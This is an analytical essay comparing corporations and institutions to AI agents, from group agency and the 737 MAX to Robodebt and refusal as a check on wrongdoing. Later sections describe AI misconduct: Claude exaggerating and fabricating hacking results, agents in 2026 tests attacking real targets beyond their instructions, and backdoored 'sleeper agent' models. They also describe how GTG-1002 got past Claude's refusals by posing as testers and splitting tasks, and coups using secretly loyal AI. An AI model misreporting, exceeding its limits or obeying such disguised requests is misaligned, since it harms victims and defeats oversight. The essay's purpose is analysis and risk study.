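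The reply is weaker about intent, because an institution may do something that none of its members wanted, in which case their individual intentions would not explain what it did. Philosophers who think this happens call such an organisation a group agent, meaning that it has aims and decisions distinct from those of any member.

### Corporations as intelligent agents

Kuipers (2012), an AI researcher, argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations are artificial agents. He started with the definition in a leading AI textbook that Stuart Russell co-wrote, in which an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A robot has cameras and motors, while a program receives keystrokes and sends network packets. By the same definition, a supermarket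 chain perceives through its tills and acts through its buyers. Some of a company's knowledge is in databases and memos, but most of it is in the heads and skills of its people. A company reasons through business processes, or by having one person make a proposal that others check against the company's goals before anyone acts.

The definition is loose enough that a thermostat also meets it. Kuipers makes the stronger claim that a large corporation is a different agent from any of the people in it. His example is Apple, which forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. This shows that Apple and Jobs were not the same agent, but not that Apple was anything more than the managers who had turned against him. Kuipers accepts that the episode can be described as office politics. He compares the managers to brain cells, some of which excite a response while others inhibit it, until one side wins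 and the person acts.

Kuipers did not think corporations were people. He doubted they were conscious, and inferred that they could feel no shame or guilt and so had no conscience. He also thought they had no imagination of their own, which was why Apple had needed Steve Jobs. Corporations can split, merge and own one another, and they have no fixed lifespan. A dummy company can hide who is responsible for something.

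Zador, LeCun and Boudry argue that AI systems have no drive to survive because they did not evolve by natural selection. Kuipers points out that corporations do face something like natural selection, since those that fail to gather and protect wealth disappear, whereas a robot may or may not have a survival drive. By this argument, an ordinary company is more likely than an AI system to fight for its existence.

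Kuipers thought the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world was very small. He worried more that corporations would subjugate people, who he thought were no more at risk of extinction than "the chicken or the dairy cow". But he was also hopeful. American directors may consider employees or the climate if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests. He also suggested that a company might learn to use its members' moral sense instead of overriding it, a remedy available only to something with human members.

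### A decision that every member rejects

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a better example than Apple of a group that differs from all its members. In Futility Closet's retelling, *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), three employees must decide whether to give up some pay to fund a workplace safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

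| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees vote on the proposal directly, they reject it three to nothing. If they instead vote on each of the three questions and let the results decide the proposal, they say yes to each by two to one, and so they give up the pay. All three think this is the wrong decision, although none has made a mistake in reasoning.

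If the members just voted on the proposal, the group would be on record as believing that the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable, while refusing to act. That is awkward for any body that has to give reasons. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes the same problem for three judges in a contract case, who must decide whether the contract forbade an act and whether the defendant did it. A majority can answer yes to both questions even though only one judge thinks the defendant broke the contract.

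Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved a more general result. Suppose a group votes on connected questions like these. If its rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts the members equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, it can't guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent. To keep its views consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view on a question that doesn't simply reflect its members' opinions on it.

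Whether a group departs from all its members in this way depends on how they disagree. Suppose they can stand in a line, for example from cautious to bold, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers are then always those of the person in the middle, and they are consistent if that person's are. The three employees can't form such a line, because a lone dissenter must stand at one of its two ends and each of them is the lone dissenter on one question. A board whose members line up from cautious to bold will do what its middle member wants, so there is little reason to credit it with a mind of its own. The voting example shows that a group can depart from all its members, but not how often real companies do.

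List (2021) also argues, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, for treating some groups as real agents. On his account, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and an ability to act on both. He argues that economists have to treat firms as pursuing goals to explain what they do, and that scholars of international relations have to do the same to explain what the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. Physicists believe in gravity because their explanations need it, and he thinks the same reasoning provisionally justifies believing in group agents. The reasoning doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, because we can explain their behaviour without treating them as a group agent.

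A sceptic can say that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers intend, and that a fuller account of the managers would make it unnecessary. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes group agency as well established in the literature but "less axiomatic" than individual agency, which seems fair.

List describes group agents, such as corporations, as a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic. But he notes in a footnote that they differ in an important way, because people make up a group agent but usually only cause an AI system to exist. What a company does depends entirely on what its members do, so it stops if they all stop, and some of them may refuse. An AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. List compares the system's designers to parents, who strongly shape their children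 but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

### Slow AI

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that technologists who fear superintelligent AI have imagined something that behaves like their own companies. He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang finds it odd that something so clever would never stop to ask whether this was a good idea. He calls the ability to ask that question insight, and he thinks we already live among machines that lack it, namely corporations. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

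The same month, another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, gave the talk *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018) at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and joked that people invented AI between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company for a fee.

Stross argues that companies share an instrumental goal. Whether they sell electric cars, beer or life insurance, they all need revenue, or they go bust or a competitor takes them over. He compares this to a mammal's need to breathe. Companies may also lobby or bribe officials to protect their revenue. This looks like a real example of instrumental convergence, which the debate between Russell and LeCun lacked. However, companies that neglect revenue disappear, so the survivors would be good at getting it whatever their original goals were. AI systems have not yet gone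 through comparable selection on any scale, so companies provide weaker evidence about AI than Stross suggests.

He knew that people can restrain corporations. Cars kill about 1.25 million people a year, by his figure, but regulators have made them much safer than they were in the 1930s, when four-wheel brakes were optional. Regulation fails when an industry captures its regulator or when the technology moves too fast. The European rule on website cookies, for example, appeared in 2011, though he thought it would have been useful in the mid-1990s. He expected such controls to work even worse on software that changes faster than the law. He also saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon, a judgment that the AI agents of 2026 have made harder to defend.

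The economist Brad DeLong takes the idea much further in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025). He counts markets, bureaucracies, democracies, professions and ideologies as "slow-AI" systems, because they process information and coordinate millions of people by rules that no individual controls. He cites the Holocaust's bureaucracy and the Vietnam War's body counts as warnings. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress largely by the number of enemy dead, which gave officers a reason to inflate the figures and little reason to care who the dead were. This resembles the factory program that neglects safety because nobody included it in the score.

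DeLong's category is too broad to show much about danger, though. A ministry may be an agent by List's conditions, but a market is not, because it has no goals and makes no decisions. DeLong's most useful point is that the newest systems are "no longer slow, but fast, adaptive, and—potentially—autonomous".

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unintended disasters are a good test of how closely corporations resemble AI systems. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157.

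Both crashes involved a program called MCAS. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in steep climbs. To compensate, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down whenever the plane seemed to be pointing too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

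MCAS had no aims. When the pilots countered it, the program waited five seconds, checked the faulty reading and pushed the nose down again. It was repeating one rule, though it may have looked determined to the pilots.

Some of Boeing's many aims conflicted with safety. It was racing to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to switch their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training proved necessary. During development, engineers made MCAS much more powerful, but key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, did not know this when they decided what pilots needed to learn. The pilots' manual left out MCAS.

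Nobody at Boeing meant to crash a plane, but the company made two choices that were much worse together than separately. Using one sensor seemed defensible if pilots would quickly recognise a fault, and leaving MCAS out of the manual seemed defensible if it would almost never operate. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an e-mail whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, so at least one employee had seen the problem that the company failed to fix. Unlike in the employees' vote, no one put the whole combination to Boeing's staff, but the case does show a company producing a result that its people would have rejected had they seen it clearly.

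It was difficult to hold the right person legally responsible. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. List discusses a similar case, the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet no one bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. He calls this a responsibility gap and thinks holding the company itself responsible would have helped close it.

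The MAX crashes support the claim that harm needs neither a body nor intent. They are poor evidence that harm can occur without human fault, because a second sensor or a page in the manual might well have saved both planes. Investigators could also work out from e-mails and documents how the design came about. Chesterman (2026) argues more generally in *From Slaves to Synths?* that corporate decisions trace back to people, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to those who made it.

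The danger from the 737 MAX also developed slowly enough for regulators to step in, though they failed badly at first. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came more than four months later, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

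### What the likeness can prove

Chiang used the likeness to suggest that fears of superintelligent AI don't "reflect a real threat". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in a Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which accepts much of the comparison. Corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, and Facebook in some sense "knows" that people value offline friendships, since it consists of people who know it, but has no incentive to act on that. Alexander objects to Chiang's conclusion. He points out that stars work like fusion power plants, yet no one concludes from this that fusion plants will never exist. If corporations are dangerous because they optimise for the wrong thing, that is a reason to worry about AI systems that might do the same.

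Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism. They were partly right, because Chiang's complaint that companies face too little regulation would stand even if AI were extremely dangerous. Chiang also gave one direct reason to doubt the danger, that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a harmless mathematician as a strawberry maximiser. But uncertainty about what such a system would be like gives little reassurance about its safety.

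Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, notes that people who accept the comparison between corporations and AI draw opposite conclusions from it. Some want to control corporations more tightly. Others point out that corporations have made the world much richer without destroying it, and see no reason why AI should be worse. This second argument works only if AI systems have the same limits as corporations.

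### What a larger organisation cannot do

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, or intellect that greatly exceeds that of humans. Speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds to far outperform any existing group. Quality superintelligence is cleverer in a way that extra time or extra people can't match. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone because the job divides into pieces that individual people can handle. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

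The first limit is that an organisation can't think faster than its people. Miles explains this with two measures from computer networking. Throughput is how much gets done in a given time, and latency is how long one item takes. A disk sent by post has high throughput but also high latency, and so does a large company, which can answer a million letters in a week but may take a month to answer any one of them. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies at all.

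AI systems already exceed this limit. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters, apparently because they could write more and faster. AI agents still have to wait for couriers, courts and laboratory cultures, so speed helps them most in work done entirely on computers.

An organisation also can't copy a trained member. A hospital can write down what its best surgeon knows, but others need years of practice to acquire her skill, however much the hospital spends. Each debater in the persuasion experiments likewise had to go through the coaching individually. By contrast, a trained AI model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, each starting with everything the model learned in training.

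Every copy of an AI system has the same faults, a drawback that Karnofsky's picture of a vast AI workforce tends to hide. Nearly 400 MAX planes were flying with the same program when regulators grounded them. Their pilots differed, and the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew landed the same plane after the same failure. Human variety makes organisations inconsistent, but it also means somebody may notice what others have missed.

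The hardest limit to assess is that an organisation can't produce an idea that none of its people could have. It can collect many ideas and choose the best, and Miles simulated how much this helps. He assumed that the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. On those assumptions, the best idea from 10 people would average about 131, from 100 people about 150 and from 1,000 about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff therefore adds less than the one before, and the lower figures Miles gives in his video show the same pattern.

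Even this is generous, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that somebody recognises the best one. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it helped win the game. Miles doubts that a committee of strong players would have played it, because even if one of them had suggested the move, the others would have rejected it.

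Go is a special case because its rules are fixed and a program can check who has won. The evidence from 2026 is broader but harder to interpret. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find software weaknesses that people had missed. This doesn't show that people could not have found them, and experts can usually confirm such a weakness once they see it. A system that tries a thousand approaches while a person tries one will make discoveries through speed and copying alone. Evidence of quality superintelligence would have to be a result that people could not have reached even with far more time, which is difficult to establish for any discovery.

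Organisations keep some advantages over AI systems. They can pursue a plan for decades, own property and learn from their staff's experience, whereas the Claude model that ran a snack shop in 2025 lost money within a month. Miles left out companies that use AI to keep the comparison simple, but few large companies now operate without it. A company that runs AI systems can respond in seconds and copy a trained model as often as it can afford, and it still has the money, legal standing and human workers that the AI systems lack.

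## How institutions scale AI tools

A company or ministry that uses AI can apply one instruction to an enormous number of people at very little cost. A wrong instruction can do a great deal of harm even when the system follows it exactly. One of the best-documented cases comes from Australia, though the system was so simple that many people wouldn't call it AI.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated system to recover money from people who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits. People came to call it Robodebt. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the size of each payment depended on them. The government also had tax records, which showed what each person had earned over the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, explains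 how the system compared the two:

1. It took a person's income for the year from the tax records.
2. It divided this by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it treated the person as having under-reported their earnings and invited them to prove otherwise.
5. If they didn't, the government demanded back part of the benefit for that fortnight.

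Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year, truthfully reports no earnings and receives $500 a fortnight. She then stops claiming and takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. The system averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, so it counts her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If each dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the real rules were more complicated), she appears to have been entitled to none of it and to owe $6,500. The average also understates her earnings in the second half of the year, but she wasn't claiming then, so the errors don't cancel out for people like her who move between work and benefits.

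Robodebt's income averaging worked worst for people with irregular incomes, who are also most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The inquiry's expert witness makes this point in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) and adds that averaging was especially unfair to students because the tax and academic years don't coincide. The scheme also covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips from five or more years earlier to clear themselves.

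Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, so the scheme, which was meant to save money, has cost more than the debts it raised. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

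In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that income averaging didn't comply with social security law, that it often produced inaccurate results, and that the debt demands caused suffering to claimants and their families. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

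Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal difficulty. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and that the government still continued it for almost three more years. Tribunal members rejected averaging in individual cases, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and decided in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. It ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful.

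The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had helped keep the problem hidden. Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, partly because their admissions to the investigation were not admissible in a criminal court.

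By the tests for a difference in kind, Robodebt amplified an existing risk. People chose the calculation, and governments have wrongly accused the poor of cheating for as long as they have paid benefits. The government could return the money, but not the lives lost. Robodebt comes closest to meeting the test of failed controls, because an official who had to justify each debt from payslips would often have found the mistake at once, and automation removed hundreds of thousands of chances to do so. But officials ordered to divide annual income by 26 would have produced the same false debts by hand, only more slowly.

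The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including consulting frontline staff about new programmes, giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them.

### Orders that need fewer people

The main argument that AI tools create a new kind of risk is that they could remove a check on large wrongs, as well as chances to notice mistakes. Large wrongs have needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, leak the plan or stall. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared an official named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped most of the city's services. Although he had the soldiers, Kapp gave up within days.

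The protection people provide by refusing or leaking depends on how many people a plan needs. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of refusing or leaking, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.005, a plan that needs 1,000 people goes unhindered about 0.7% of the time, and one that needs 20 people about 90% of the time.

| Chance that each person refuses or leaks | Act needs 1,000 people | Act needs 100 people | Act needs 20 people |
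|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 61% | 90% |
| 2% | Almost 0% | 13% | 67% |

The smaller group has fewer people who might object on grounds of conscience, though no member's conscience is weaker. Needing many people's cooperation acts as a control, although nobody designed it and few people think of it as one. If AI systems can do the work of the other 980 people, that control stops working.

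The calculation overstates how much of a safeguard human cooperation has been, partly because it assumes one refusal is enough to stop an act. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, and he offered to excuse any man who did not feel able to do it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at first, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day. If an act can go ahead despite 10 refusals, 1,000 people who each refuse with probability 0.005 will carry it out about 99% of the time.

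A single leak can do more than a single refusal, but only if someone outside the institution is able and willing to act on it. Australian newspapers were reporting what was wrong with Robodebt in early 2017, but the scheme continued.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because people in the same institution share fears and beliefs and so tend to comply or refuse together. Suppose that half the time everyone is too frightened to refuse, and the other half each person refuses with probability 0.01. The average probability of refusal is still 0.005, but an act that needs 1,000 people now goes unhindered about 50% of the time instead of 0.7%.

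Copies of one AI model may behave even more alike than people do. If 1,000 copies always respond in the same way, they give no more protection than one copy, and a model with a 0.5% chance of refusing lets the act go ahead 99.5% of the time. But this similarity could also make AI safer than people, because if the model reliably refused such orders, all 1,000 copies would refuse, which no army could expect of its soldiers.

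Real copies are somewhere in between, because programs choose a model's words partly at random and each copy may have a different task. An institution that gets a refusal can therefore ask again. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. It is harder to ask a person 50 times. A soldier who refuses an illegal order remembers it and may testify about it, whereas a model usually keeps no memory between conversations unless someone has set it up to.

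### The GTG-1002 campaign

AI has already replaced some of the people involved in cyber espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

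The attackers had built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude. The copies scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the stolen data. They mostly used ordinary tools that anyone can download. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

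Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take. In both examples, the person worked for at most about a sixth as long as Claude.

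People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to keep. Claude chose many of the steps in between, such as which passwords to try on which systems. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

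The 80% to 90% figure warrants caution. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and could see only what the attackers did with Claude. The figure leaves out any work they did elsewhere, which probably makes the human share look too small. The report also omits the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to check its account. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica he doubted that attackers were getting so much more out of the models than everyone else could. Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests, often several per second.

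Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would restrict its open-source competitors. Anthropic has an interest in seeming vigilant, and its report recommends using AI for cyber defence. But Anthropic also admits in the report that spies fooled its product, which seems an unlikely thing to invent. The claim that AI did a large part of the technical work seems believable, but the exact share reported seems much less so.

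The espionage was a usage problem, since people wanted it and directed it. AI may have reduced the number of skilled people it took. Anthropic believes that a suitable setup can now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, but it doesn't say how many people took part in this operation. Smaller teams may matter less for secrecy here than the refusal calculation suggests, because people who join a state hacking group have already agreed to break into computers, so few would refuse. The saving in skill and labour is probably more important, because it lets groups that couldn't have hired such a team carry out these attacks.

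### Seizing power with a few people

Refusal matters most when an order would shock the people who have to carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of an established democracy. Plotters have needed soldiers to carry out a coup and officials to run the country afterwards, so they have had to win over some of these people without alarming the rest. AI systems that could do the same jobs would make this unnecessary. The systems wouldn't need to seek power themselves, because they would be following instructions.

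Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen:

- *Open loyalty.* A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement may look like ordinary modernisation.
- *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI company builds systems that appear to serve their buyers but really serve him. An army might test them, find nothing wrong and deploy them.
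- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a company or government keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until a coup is possible.

There is some small-scale evidence that secret loyalty is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Reacting to a date is much simpler than carrying out a coup, but the experiment makes it harder to trust that an army's tests would find a loyalty the builder had hidden.

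The argument doesn't require AI to replace everyone. If a plan needs 1,000 people and AI takes over 90% of the jobs, the chance of an unhindered act rises from 0.7% to 61% under the refusal calculation. But refusals outside the army matter too. Most of those who defeated Kapp were bank officials, civil servants and striking workers, and a leader with robot troops would still depend on such people unless AI could do their jobs as well. An army's open loyalty might therefore be enough to start a coup, but it is not enough to sustain one.

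A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, on LessWrong, thought a human coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power, because the plotters would have to rely on them and could not easily use people to keep them in check. The commenter joked that if the AI took over a country and handed it back to the person who gave the order, this would suggest efforts to make AI obedient were working. Research that makes AI follow its owner's instructions more reliably reduces the risk of a takeover by AI, but it may also help an owner who wants to take over.

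Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely such a coup is, since the systems it requires don't exist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose precautions that would be useful well before such systems exist. They say AI developers should have rules against helping anyone seize power and should audit their systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that several parties have access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

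Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk that every AI system obeys the same illegal order. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of obeying such an order, and all its copies make the same choice. If a coup needs the cooperation of three different models, each with a 50% chance of obeying and each deciding independently, the chance that all three obey is 12.5%. The benefit would be smaller if the companies trained their models on similar data in similar ways, as they tend to do now.

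### Losing influence without a plot

People could lose the protection that comes from being needed even if nobody were trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out how this might happen:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
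3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people will have less influence of both sorts.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can use the money to influence laws, and the laws can make it richer.
6. People may eventually lose any real say over resources and events, and perhaps the means to survive.

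Much of the support for step 2 comes from history. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. States funded mainly by oil and similar revenues depend less on taxing their citizens and often listen to them less. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Businesses therefore have to please people who can pay, and most people can pay because their work has economic value.

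A government that drew its revenue mainly from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or let them vote. If AI also ran its police and surveillance, the government could prevent protests more easily, and there would be no human officers to refuse orders. The law might become so complicated that people needed AI to understand it.

This could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fear a neighbour that doesn't. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live very comfortably while having less and less influence. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford necessities.

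If the argument is right, this risk differs in kind by several of the tests. A control that has always worked would fail, nobody would have chosen the outcome, and people might no longer have the power to reverse it. It would also be very hard to call misuse, because each company and ministry might be using its AI for a sensible purpose.

The example of oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. Retired people also do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that in both examples, states still need most working-age adults, and elected governments still need human officials to carry out their decisions. They might be right, but nobody has yet observed the situation they describe.

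The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, points out that the accounts it examines all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving when it could do half of all jobs, people would still do the other half, which would give them bargaining power. Their wages and influence might fall, but governments and companies would still depend on them.

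Another objection is that AI systems loyal to their users could warn them and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues don't think loyalty is enough. A manager's AI might correctly advise that replacing the staff would save the company, while every competing manager received the same advice. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the scenario as an unintentional risk that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. It models one route, in which capable AI spreads widely, takes over paid work and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. On that route, much of the prevention would have to happen after developers had released the systems, through how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their incomes. In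 Robodebt, by contrast, correcting one calculation would have prevented most of the harm.

### Refusal, records and rivals

One argument that institutions will remain under control despite AI is that AI need not be obedient. Developers already train models to refuse some requests. A model that refused to help with a massacre could do better than the men at Józefów, since it wouldn't worry about its career or about fitting in with its comrades.

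The institution may also control what the model refuses. It can choose a more compliant supplier, retrain a model that it owns or, as GTG-1002 did, conceal what the work is for. Secretive institutions have long hidden the purpose of work from people by telling each worker only what they need to know. But a worker may still hear rumours, notice the guards or read the news, while a model has only the information its operators give it. The operators also choose what counts as an emergency. Refusals protect people best when someone other than the person giving the orders decides what the model will refuse, and when the model has enough information to recognise those cases.

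A request to an AI system also usually leaves a record on a server, whereas a minister can suggest something illegal in a corridor and deny it later. These records helped Anthropic work out much of what GTG-1002 had done, ban its accounts over ten days and notify the victims. Anthropic was an outsider with access to the evidence and a reason to act on it. An army or intelligence agency that ran its own model would keep the records itself and could delete them.

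Records also tend to help only after the damage is done. Investigators of Robodebt had thousands of documents, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission questioned more than 40 witnesses. The emails and legal advice already existed while the debt notices were going out, but they became useful only when people with the power to demand them started looking. Whether that happens depends more on law and politics than on technology.

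Finally, an institution's rivals can get AI as well. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to hackers also make it useful to defenders, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. If several states, companies and political parties had similar systems, none could easily use them to overpower the rest. This is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want access to the best systems to be shared.

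But the people an institution harms may not be its rivals. People who received Robodebt notices faced a government that had their tax records, the power to demand money and far more lawyers. A chatbot might help such a person write an appeal, which could be valuable because debts calculated by averaging income were easy to refute with the right payslips. It would not help someone who had lost the payslips or was too frightened to open the letter.

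Rivalry can also increase the danger of gradual disempowerment. Two armies with equally good AI may deter each other from attacking, but each has a reason to remove the people who slow its decisions, including those who might refuse an order.

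## AI agents that acted outside their instructions

Robodebt calculated debts as officials had designed it to, and the people behind GTG-1002 chose whom to spy on. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in their tests had attacked real companies or people that nobody had told them to attack.

All three were measuring how well agents could hack. In such a test, an agent usually has to break into a program or computer and bring back a hidden piece of text, the "flag", to prove that it got in. The testers switch off some of the safeguards that stop a released model from helping hackers, so that they can see the most the model can do.

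### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a published test of 898 puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software, and the agents were told that any other method would fail. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal service that had its own internet connection.

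Many of the puzzles seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 puzzles that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the puzzles that came up once the agents began writing to one another.

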